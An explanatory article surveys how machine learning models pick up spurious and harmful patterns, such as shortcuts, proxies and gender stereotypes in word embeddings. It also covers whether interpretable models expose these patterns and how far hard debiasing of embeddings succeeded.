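# Spurious and harmful patterns learned from data, and whether interpretable models expose them

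## How models learn unintended patterns, and what makes a model readable

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. To estimate house prices, for example, a developer collects records of past sales, chooses a general form of calculation with adjustable numbers, and runs a training procedure that sets those numbers so that the results come as close as possible to the recorded prices. The finished calculation is called a model. Its inputs, such as floor area or postcode, are called features, and in the simplest models the adjustable numbers are weights that multiply the features. Lenders use such models to score borrowers, courts use them to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and employers use them to filter job applications.

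Models also learn patterns that nobody wanted. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that many language programs use to represent words, completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. One popular remedy is to prefer models that people can read, on the grounds that visible bad patterns are easier to find and fix. That claim rests on several assumptions, some of which could hold even if others fail.

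### Why training rewards any regularity that helps

Training reduces prediction error on the examples at hand, and it takes no account of why a regularity holds. A small case shows what follows. Snow delays a town's buses by ten minutes, and nothing else delays them. On snowy mornings the depot also hangs a yellow notice at its gate, which has no effect on traffic. The model is

delay = a × snow + b × notice

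where snow and notice equal 1 when present and 0 when absent. During the winter that supplies the training data, the notice goes up on every snowy day and on no other. On such data only the sum of a and b matters. The true weights, a = 10 and b = 0, give no error, but neither do a = 0 and b = 10. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, starts here with both weights at zero and moves them in small steps in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Since snow and notice are the same column of numbers, every step changes both weights equally, and training ends at a = 5 and b = 5. The next winter a new manager forgets the notice when it snows and hangs it up for other reasons.

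| Day | Snow | Notice | Real delay | Predicted delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training winter, snowy | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Training winter, clear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next winter, snow without notice | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Next winter, notice without snow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The problem gets worse if the log simply records the notice as 3 instead of 1. Gradient descent then ends at a = 1 and b = 3, so the notice accounts for nine of the ten minutes. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) analyses this effect in general. Among all the weights that fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent tends towards the set with the smallest sum of squares, and an irrelevant feature can make that sum smaller. With the original coding, the sum is 5² + 5² = 50, compared with 10² = 100 for the true answer.

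A single exception in the data can be enough to stop a model from relying on an irrelevant feature, but regularisation can undo this. Suppose the notice is missing on one of ten snowy days. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, then gives snow a weight of exactly a = 10 and the notice a weight of exactly b = 0. But practitioners often add a penalty on large weights (regularisation) to keep a model from fitting noise. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, the answer moves to about a = 6.6 and b = 3.1, so the model uses the notice again. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a more general result. In its setting, linear regression learns nothing from the irrelevant feature without a penalty, but does learn from it with regularisation. Neural networks behave similarly. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due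 to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports that ordinary training makes them rely on unstable cues even in tasks where a stable feature completely determines the right answer.

The notice in the bus example adds nothing to accuracy, but an unwanted feature often does, and training then favours it much more strongly. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) work through a model with a cause, an outcome equal to the cause plus noise, and a consequence equal to the outcome plus a little more noise. When the noise in the outcome has a variance of 10, the best weights for predicting the outcome are 1/11 on the cause and 10/11 on the consequence. The average squared error is then about 0.9, compared with 10 when using the cause alone. If the consequence later loses its link to the outcome but keeps its usual spread, the error rises to about 36, which is worse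 than the 20 that would come from guessing the average every time. A person who read the two weights could tell which predictor was stronger, but not which was the cause.

Language models show the same effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered a set of restaurant reviews so that every review mentioning "ambiance" was positive and every other review was negative. A model trained on these 4,038 examples learned to predict a positive review whenever the word appeared.

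### Shortcut learning

Developers normally split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This check would not expose the bus model's mistake, because days held back from the first winter contain the same coincidence and the model would predict them perfectly.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In one example, a small neural network learned to sort pictures of stars and moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had used location. At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, location, and the number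 of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data showed that people intended the rule to be shape. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same operations at every position in the picture.

A model therefore learns a shortcut only when the data contain a misleading correlation and the training method lets the model rely on it. Cows mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts cows, and a model trained only to tell cows from other animals can rely on the grass without learning more about cows. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger datasets remove such correlations, and later evidence supports them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 misleading correlations that affect large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In one example, a model classes a person walking with ski poles as skiing.

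A coincidence in the data is not necessarily a fault in the model, because the model may use only some of the available correlations. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, treats an attribute as correlated with a label when its presence changes the label's probability, or P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), and then tests separately whether the trained model relies on it. The formula does not distinguish bad correlations from others, since snow and the notice both satisfy it.

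### Spurious patterns and harmful patterns

A spurious pattern is a regularity that predicts well in the training data but fails when conditions change, because it does not reflect what the task is about. A harmful pattern is a learned regularity whose use hurts or wrongs people, whether or not it predicts accurately. Some patterns are both, but neither property implies the other. For example, the weight on the depot's notice was spurious from the start but caused no problems until the manager changed.

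An accurate pattern that does harm is a harder case. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, note that women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would be accurate but would also reinforce a stereotype. They call this historical bias, and it persists even with perfect measurement and sampling. The harm here is representational, meaning that a system demeans or stereotypes a group. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds loans, jobs or other resources from a group.

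Researchers use the term "spurious correlation" in different senses. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers objected to the correlations they studied. The objection was that the correlation fails to generalise in 44% of the papers, that it is irrelevant to the task in 36%, that it is harmful in 28%, and that a human would not use it in 18%, with some papers raising several objections. Only 12 papers used the statistical definition, under which a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang's examples show that these objections don't always apply together. In a popular set of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, so models that classify hair colour tend to use gender as a cue, but Bell and Wang think this is unlikely to do much representational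 harm. In online messages, mentions of minority groups do correlate with abuse, and the correlation is stable, but a filter that uses it will block harmless posts by and about those groups.

Testing a model on data from changed conditions can expose a spurious pattern, because accuracy falls when the pattern no longer holds. A stereotype that holds in both the old and new data won't cause that drop, so someone has to object to it on other grounds.

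Many harmful patterns work through proxies, which are inputs or targets that stand in for something else, as a postcode may stand in for race. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes the typical case as a neutral-looking feature that substitutes for a legally protected characteristic. Deleting the protected characteristic from the data is a weak remedy because, as *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) points out, a model can effectively recreate it from the remaining features. The same paper finds no single clear definition of proxy discrimination, only a cluster of related concerns.

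The target a model predicts can also be a proxy, and this is easier to overlook. Police data record arrests, not crimes, and Suresh and Guttag observe that heavier policing of minority communities changes the relationship between the two. They also imagine two colleagues. One fixes a smile detector that works badly on women by adding more pictures of women. The other tries the same approach with a model that rates job candidates, but it doesn't help, because the model predicts human assessors' scores rather than how qualified the candidates are. Someone who studied only the hiring model's inputs and weights could miss the fault, which lies in the choice of what to predict.

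### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

An interpretable model is one whose own structure a person can read and follow from input to output. Lipton calls this property transparency and distinguishes three versions. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the input and weights in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and step has a meaning in ordinary words. The third version, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, such as whether it can be proved to reach a unique solution.

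A simple type of model does not guarantee any of these properties. A linear model with thousands of features is not simulatable, and one whose features are elaborate statistical constructions is not decomposable. Lipton adds that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. Even a readable weight can mislead. The association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency, so a reader who saw only that weight might misjudge whether the model is sound.

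A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's behaviour that a separate method produces afterwards. It may be a sentence, a heat map of the parts of a picture that most affect the output, a simple model that imitates the opaque one near a single case, or a set of similar examples. Developers can then keep whatever model predicts best, but Lipton warns that the explanation may be plausible and misleading.

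Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, turns that danger into a general objection. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, one could throw the model away and use the explanation. So it must be wrong somewhere, and an explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases leaves the user unsure about all of them. Agreement on outputs is not enough in any case, since an imitation may reach the same answers from different features. Rudin would have developers build readable models from the start, by making simplicity part of what training optimises:

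share of training examples misclassified + λ × size of the model

Here size may mean the number of rules, and λ sets how much the error may rise for each rule removed. At λ = 0.01, the limit is one percentage point per rule.

Rudin calls it a myth that simple models must be less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns, where simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. The theoretical argument concerns what Rudin calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict a given dataset about equally well. Finite data usually allow many such models, and if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. Rudin offers this as a reason to expect simple models to exist and concedes that finding them can take hard computation and expert time. The argument is reasonable as a claim about accuracy but helps less with spurious patterns, because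 "delay = 10 × notice" belongs to the same set as "delay = 10 × snow" and is just as short.

Post hoc methods can also expose shortcuts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers planted five correlations and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three. It described the fourth as a continuous sound, when the actual cue was wind, and it raised no false alarms. Finding planted cues is an easier test than finding shortcuts in an unmodified dataset.

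### The transparency argument in four steps

The transparency argument is that readable models protect against bad patterns. For this to work, the pattern must be readable in the model, and someone must notice it, judge it to be wrong, and be able to repair it. Each of the well-known cases of unintended learning tests one or more of these four steps, and success at one is little evidence of success at the next.

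Advocates of interpretable models tend to assume that people who can read a model will notice its flaws. Rudin discusses an X-ray model that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images and writes that with an interpretable model "this issue would never have gone unnoticed". This is a prediction about what people would notice, so experiments can test it.

A readable model can still be hard to judge. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes inscrutable models, which nobody can follow, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules people can follow without seeing why they should hold. Making a model more readable addresses only inscrutability. People mostly rely on intuition to judge a rule once it has been described, which Selbst and Barocas find unsatisfying because machine learning is useful partly for finding relationships that defy intuition.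 They would have reviewers ask how and why the developers built the model as they did. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) similarly separates description from judgement in software. One algorithm detects where a model uses a proxy, and a judgement from outside the program determines whether that use is inappropriate. If it is, another algorithm removes it.

Setting a spurious feature's weight to zero does not always repair a model. In the bus model, deleting b and leaving a at 5 makes the forecast for every snowy day five minutes short, so the company has to retrain the model without the notice. But *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* gives a linear example in which dropping the spurious feature and retraining lowers the error for some groups and raises it for others, depending on which of the remaining features vary most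 within each group.

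## Gender stereotypes in word embeddings and how they were found

Word embeddings are an awkward first test for the transparency argument, because a reader can see every number in them but can't interpret any single one. The best-known embedding, which Google published as a free download, gives a vector of 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. In 2016 two research groups nevertheless showed that embeddings contain gender stereotypes, by measuring the vectors' positions relative to one another.

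### How word2vec learns from neighbouring words

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, the method used to train the Google vectors. One version, continuous bag-of-words, predicts a hidden word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. The other, skip-gram, predicts a word's neighbours from the word itself. The documentation at Cultural Cartography quotes Mikolov as saying that the Google vectors were trained with the bag-of-words version on 100 billion words of news, which took about nine hours.

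Skip-gram is the easier version to write down. In Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, the probability of finding word o near word i is

p(o | i) = exp(u_o · v_i) / Σ_w exp(u_w · v_i)

where v_i is the vector of the word at hand and u_o is a second vector that each word has for its role as a neighbour. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The sum below the line runs over the whole vocabulary, which makes the formula slow to compute, so Mikolov and colleagues offer a shortcut, negative sampling. For each real neighbour in the text, the program draws a few random words. It then adjusts the vectors so that the product rises for the real neighbour and falls for the random ones.

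Nobody labels the words by gender or meaning. Training moves two words closer together if they keep appearing near the same other words, even if they rarely appear side by side. This matters for stereotypes because writers tend to leave out what readers would assume. As Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", so a program that only counted word pairs would class nursing as male. In the embedding, however, "nurse" is closer to "female".

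### Analogies as vector arithmetic

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Mikolov and colleagues found that differences between vectors also capture relationships between words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". They built a test of nearly 20,000 analogy questions like this one, covering capital cities, plurals, family terms and other relationships.

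Four invented vectors show the steps for "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" The calculation is

doctor − man + woman = (1, 5, −1) − (4, 0, −1) + (4, 0, 1) = (1, 5, 1)

and the program then looks for the word closest to (1, 5, 1).

| Word | Invented vector | Cosine with (1, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | (1, 5, −1) | 0.93 |
| nurse | (1, 4, 3) | 0.91 |
| woman | (4, 0, 1) | 0.23 |
| man | (4, 0, −1) | 0.14 |

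"Doctor" ranks first, but the standard method excludes the three words in the question from the search, so it returns "nurse". This rule does little harm with family terms or capital cities, because the right answer is never one of those three words. It became a problem when researchers began to use analogies as evidence of bias.

### The gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with the Google News vectors. They remark that one might have hoped for little gender bias in these vectors, because many of the news writers are professional journalists. They kept 26,377 lower-case words and short phrases from the 50,000 most frequent entries and scaled every vector to length 1.

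The difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" roughly indicates gender in such a space, but any one pair is unreliable. "Man", for instance, is also a verb and an exclamation. The researchers therefore took ten pairs, including she–he, mother–father, girl–boy and Mary–John, and subtracted one vector from the other in each. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the ten differences varied most. This direction, which they called g and treated as the gender direction, accounted for most of the variation, whereas ten random vectors show no such dominant direction. In the invented example, woman − man = (0, 0, 2), so g is (0, 0, 1). The cosine with g is −0.19 for "doctor" and 0.59 for "nurse".

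The same direction captures both definitions and stereotypes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, listed words they considered gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words with stereotypical associations, such as "sewing". Whether a word was nearer to "she" or to "he" matched the expected gender for 92% of the first list and 89% of the second. Because the geometry alone does not separate legitimate associations from objectionable ones, Bolukbasi and colleagues had to use dictionary definitions and their own judgement to decide which words ought to be neutral before they tried to remove the gender component from those words.

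The researchers projected occupation words onto the line from "he" to "she" to see which gender each job leaned toward. The most female were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and the most male were maestro, skipper and protege. Ten US workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, male or neutral, and their ratings agreed only moderately with the projections (rank correlation 0.51). The ranking was stable across embeddings, as one trained on web pages with a different method gave a similar order (rank correlation 0.81).

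Across 327 occupations, the average lean, measured as the absolute cosine with g, was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues read this as a substantial gender component, but random vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05. The better evidence is that the leans follow recognisable stereotypes.

Gender also affects similarities between words whose definitions don't involve gender. "Receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football". To estimate how much of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" comes from gender, the researchers removed each vector's component along g and rescaled the rest to length 1, which reduced the similarity by 67%.

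Finally, they generated analogies without choosing an occupation in advance. Given "she" and "he", their program scored every pair of words x and y by

cos(she − he, x − y), if the distance between x and y is at most 1; otherwise 0

The distance limit keeps the two words related in meaning. Ten workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. For 72 pairs, such as queen–king, at least five workers considered the pair appropriate, and for 29, such as nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry, at least five saw a gender stereotype.

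### The word embedding association test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In that test, people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. If they respond faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, psychologists infer that they associate flowers with pleasantness. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with cosine similarity between word vectors and mostly kept the psychologists' word lists, which left them fewer choices to make. Their main embedding was trained on 840 billion words of web text with a method called GloVe.

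The test needs two sets of attribute words, A and B, for example male and female terms. The association score of a word w is its average similarity to the first set minus its average similarity to the second:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over b in B

With A = {man} and B = {woman}, the invented vectors give "doctor" a score of 0.23 − 0.14 = 0.09 and "nurse" a score of 0.05 − 0.33 = −0.29, after rounding. The full test compares two equal sets of target words, X and Y, such as science words and arts words. Its effect size is

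d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

To check whether chance could explain the result, the test splits the target words into two equal sets in other ways and measures how often the difference is larger.

Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every human association they tested. These are six of the results:

| Target words | Attribute words | d in the embedding | d in people |
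|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.66 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 1.81 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.24 | 1.47 |

The two columns of effect sizes are not comparable, because the "subjects" in the embedding test are words. The 1.81 for careers and families does not mean that the embedding is more than twice as biased as the people. d measures how cleanly the two target sets separate, and it can never exceed 2 because the standard deviation covers both sets together. It would stay the same if every association score shrank to a tenth of its size. A large d also does not require the sets to lean in opposite directions.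 Science and arts words could both be closer to the male terms, with the science words closer.

A separate comparison with employment data avoids some of these difficulties. Caliskan and colleagues used a slightly different formula to score 50 occupation words for their association with female terms. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in US statistics for 2015. Caliskan and colleagues then repeated the scoring on the Google News vectors, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88. The 50 occupations were a favourable selection, however, because the embedding had vectors only for single words. "Chemical engineer" became "engineer", and jobs without a suitable one-word name were left out. The review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* cites work by Garg and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.50 between occupational gender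 bias in Google News vectors and employment data.

Much of what these measurements pick up therefore accurately describes who does which job, like the image search for "CEO" that returns few women. The harm comes from how embeddings are used. In a hypothetical example from Bolukbasi and colleagues, a search engine uses an embedding to rank the pages of a university's computer science students. If two pages were identical except for the names John and Mary, John's would rank higher because the embedding places male names closer to computing terms.

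### What the analogies can prove

The homemaker analogy made the problem famous but is the weakest evidence for it. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, changed the standard program so that it could answer with a word from the question, then repeated the well-known questions with the Google News vectors.

| Question | Standard answer | Answer with input words allowed |
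|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

The standard rule for completing analogies excludes the words in the query, so "man is to doctor as woman is to X" could not return "doctor", however neutral the embedding. Mikolov and colleagues stated the rule in 2013, and Bolukbasi and colleagues explain it in an appendix, but Nissim and colleagues believe that few people who repeated the examples knew about it.

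The analogy is still not a good test when the rule is lifted. Accuracy on the general analogy questions drops from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program returns one of the words it started with. For example, it completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "king". This method would often return "doctor" from a biased embedding too, as it does with the invented vectors above, so the unrestricted answers do not show that the embedding is unbiased.

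Analogy queries are often ambiguous. When "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" returns "gynecologist", the answer may reflect the sex of the patients rather than the doctors, since replacing "woman" with "dog" gives "veterinarian". Researchers can also pick the answers that suit them. Nissim and colleagues describe a paper on racial bias in which researchers accidentally ran their query backwards and still found an example that seemed to support their hypothesis.

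The pair generator that Bolukbasi and colleagues used has a related limitation. Its formula gives the pair doctor–doctor a score of zero because the difference between the two words is zero, so every analogy must contain two different words. The results also depend on the distance limit and the size of the vocabulary. By changing these settings, Nissim and colleagues obtained "doctors", "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist" or "woman" for "man is to doctor as woman is to". The cut-off at 50,000 words had excluded both "gynecologist" and "computer programmer". The title analogy came from the standard method, not from the generator.

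The objection does not affect the other findings, because they do not depend on a search for the nearest word. The occupations still line up between "he" and "she" much as the crowd workers expected, the association tests still separate careers from families, and the scores still track employment. The objection partly applies to the 29 stereotyped pairs. They run roughly parallel to she–he, and people recognised stereotypes in them, but their number is a poor measure of how biased the embedding is, because the generator could not produce a neutral pair. Nissim and colleagues hold that embeddings encode human biases, and object only to using analogies to show this.

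The association test's results depend on which words go on the lists, so *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) recalculates its scores many times on random resamples of the words. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes to correct the uneven geometry of embedding spaces before running the test. A research note by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, tried several measures on six common embeddings and concluded that no single measure fully captures bias.

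### Tracing an association to particular documents

If an embedding acquires its associations from text, it should be possible to find out which text. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, define a document's contribution as

contribution = effect size with the document − effect size after retraining without it

Retraining once for every article in a newspaper archive would take far too long, so they estimate the result. GloVe first counts how often each word j occurs near each word i, giving a table of counts X_ij. It then fits vectors so that

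w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j ≈ log X_ij

where w_i is the word's vector, u_j is the neighbour's vector, and b_i and c_j are adjustable constants. Deleting an article subtracts its counts from the table. Brunet and colleagues hold the neighbour vectors and the constants fixed and calculate how far each w_i would move in response. This uses influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a fitted model changes when some of its data change. Since the association test involves only a few dozen words, the program needs to update only those that occur in the article.

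They checked the estimates by removing groups of articles and retraining. Across their experiments, the predicted changes explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the actual ones. Removing a group changed the effect size significantly for 38 of the 40 groups the method singled out, compared with 2 of 36 random groups. Simply counting word pairs did much worse. In a small Wikipedia corpus, removing the ten articles that counting identified as most responsible lowered the science–arts effect size by 4%, while removing the ten that the new method identified lowered it by 40%.

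The main corpus was 20 years of *New York Times* articles, where the effect size for science and arts was 1.14. Removing 0.07% of the articles reversed its sign. When Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the effect in GloVe, less than 1% of the corpus, the effect size in word2vec, a different kind of embedding, also fell, from 1.35 to 0.11.

People can read these articles, unlike the vectors, and the effects of most of the 50 most influential ones make sense. Obituaries of male scientists strengthened the association between science and men, as did a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. An article about the barriers facing women in astronomy weakened it. But a guide to events on Long Island strengthened the association even though it mentioned a meeting of a women's science group. Some of the most influential articles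 contained only synonyms of the science or arts words in the test, so a search of the archive for the test words would have missed them.

Part of the reversal comes from the test itself, so it is less dramatic than it sounds. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words on their lists. A rare word's vector is learned from few examples, so a handful of articles can change it a lot, and because the effect size is an average over short lists, a change in one word can shift the score. Brunet and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this to manipulate the score. The finding does not show that 0.07% of the newspaper created the stereotype, or that deleting those articles would remove it from words outside the test. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) extends the approach to word2vec and uses it to fine-tune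 models so that their measured bias changes.

### How far the structure helped

The individual numbers in an embedding have no meaning because the skip-gram formula uses only dot products, which do not change when all the vectors rotate together. Every rotation of a finished embedding predicts the training text equally well, and nothing in the formula favours a version in which, say, the 17th number stands for gender. The invented vectors kept gender in the third position only to make the sums easy to follow. A rotation by 45 degrees in the plane of the last two numbers turns "doctor" into (1, 4.2, 2.8) and "nurse" into (1, 0.7, 4.9). Both third numbers are now positive, so they no longer show that the two words lean in opposite directions on gender, although every cosine between the four words is unchanged.

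In Lipton's terms, an embedding is not decomposable, so it fails the first step of the transparency argument if reading a model means looking at its parts. The researchers instead used the regularity of the space. Rotation preserves distances and relative directions, and gender happened to lie largely along one direction, which they could find with a few subtractions. This was an advantage over a model whose internal numbers follow no simple geometry. But it helped only people who already had a question, because they had to choose the ten word pairs or the lists of male and female terms.

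Word2vec appeared in 2013. Three years later, Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that none of the hundreds or thousands of papers on word embeddings had recognised how sexist the embeddings were, although they credit the historian Ben Schmidt with identifying the bias independently in 2015. By then, as Brunet and colleagues note, word embeddings were in broad industrial use. Their users had all the vectors and could have quickly measured the distance from "nurse" to "she".

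Later studies applied the association test to more languages and newer models. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applies translated versions of the gender tests to embeddings from 82 language editions of Wikipedia and from web text in 75 languages. Newer language models give a word different vectors in different sentences, and *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) notes that gender bias appears in these models as well. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) ran the association test on two recent embedding models, from the Gemma and Qwen3 families, with 40 synthetic job postings in place of single words. Postings that stressed assertive, "agentic" qualities lay closer to male terms than those that stressed "communal" ones, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45.

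A bias in a word embedding can go unnoticed if nobody thinks to test for it. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an expert in the United States who tests for race and gender bias but doesn't consider caste, and so misses associations with certain Indian surnames. The paper presents a program that automatically generates association tests from a list of names. Crowd workers found that the associations it identified in three public embeddings largely matched human stereotypes. Users don't have to name a group in advance, but the program can find only associations that its list of names and the embedding's vocabulary allow, and people still have to decide which ones are objectionable.

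## Attempts to remove gender bias from word embeddings, and what they left behind

In the same paper that introduced the gender direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues presented hard debiasing, a procedure that edits a finished embedding to delete that direction, without retraining. It worked very well by their own measure, but within three years other researchers had recovered most of the stereotypes from the edited vectors.

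### Hard debiasing step by step

To decide which words should be gender-neutral, Bolukbasi and colleagues found it easier to list the exceptions. They collected words whose dictionary definitions include terms such as "female", "brother" or "wife", then discarded unsuitable ones by hand, such as "mating", whose definition mentions a female but which applies to both sexes. This left 218 gender-specific words among the 26,377 they studied. They trained a classifier on that list, used it to identify 6,449 gender-specific words in the full set of 3 million, and treated the rest as neutral.

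The next step, neutralising, subtracts each neutral word's component along the gender direction g and rescales what is left to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / length of (w − (w · g) g)

In the invented vectors used earlier, g is (0, 0, 1), so w · g is the third number. "Nurse" goes from (1, 4, 3) to (1, 4, 0), and "doctor" from (1, 5, −1) to (1, 5, 0). Rescaling turns these into (0.24, 0.97, 0) and (0.20, 0.98, 0). "Man" and "woman" are gender-specific, so they keep their third numbers.

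| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| nurse, woman | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| nurse, man | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| doctor, woman | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| doctor, man | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The invented "man" and "woman" differ only in gender, but real pairs differ in other ways too. "Babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and part of that difference lies outside the gender direction. The last step, equalising, therefore replaces both words' values outside the gender direction with their average, and gives the words gender components of equal size and opposite sign. Suppose "grandmother" is (0.8, 0, 0.6) and "grandfather" is (0.48, 0.64, −0.6), where the third coordinate is gender. They become (0.64, 0.32, 0.70) and (0.64, 0.32, −0.70). If "babysit" is (1, 0, 0), its cosines with the two words change from 0.8 and 0.48 to 0.64 for both.

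Equalising also destroys some useful differences between words. English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but can't "grandmother" one, and a language program may need that distinction. Bolukbasi and colleagues offered a softer version that preserves more of the original distances, but it removed less of the bias.

They ran their analogy generator again on the debiased embedding, and the share of pairs that crowd workers judged to be stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same. Scores on two standard tests of word similarity went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on an analogy test stayed at 57.0, so the method apparently made the embedding fairer with almost no loss of performance.

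### What remained in the edited vectors

Hard debiasing makes every neutral word exactly as close to "he" as to "she". This follows from the algebra, so measuring it can't reveal a failure. Neutral words could still cluster by stereotype, which Bolukbasi and colleagues called indirect bias. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth to measure it against and could offer only encouraging examples, such as "receptionist" no longer being among the occupations most associated with softball rather than football.

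Most of these links survive because the gender direction contributes little to the similarity between most words. For two words w and v of length 1, it contributes (w · g)(v · g) to their cosine. The average occupation word has a lean of 0.08, so for two such words leaning the same way, the contribution is only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. If their cosine was 0.40, neutralising lowers it to 0.396. Even for two words with leans of 0.3, the cosine drops only from 0.50 to 0.45.

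In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured the gender bias left in the hard-debiased Google News embedding and in GN-GloVe, which Zhao and colleagues had published in 2018. GN-GloVe is trained to push gender information into the last number of each vector so that users can remove it by dropping that number.

First, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original embedding, leaving out words gendered by definition. A standard clustering program then sorted these words' debiased vectors into two groups without any information about gender. Second, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gender-leaning words and had it predict the original lean of 4,000 others. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male.

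| Test | Hard debiasing, before and after | GN-GloVe, ordinary GloVe and debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original lean | 99.9%, 92.5% | 100%, 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25%, 88.88% | 98.65%, 96.53% |
| Correlation of original lean with male neighbours | 0.741, 0.686 | 0.773, 0.736 |

Guessing would score about 50% on the first two tests. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". In association tests that used first names instead of words like "she", women's names were still associated with family and men's names with careers.

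These percentages reflect topic as well as prejudice. The extreme words included "bra" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other, and a program could separate many of them by topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues had deliberately kept such topics together, since an embedding that no longer grouped words about fashion or football would be of little use. But Gonen and Goldberg point out that an application can discriminate through these groupings. A model trained on biased hiring decisions could learn to mark down some female-typed words in a résumé and then extend the penalty to similar words, without using "she". Their classifier generalized in the same way, from 1,000 words to 4,000 it had not seen.

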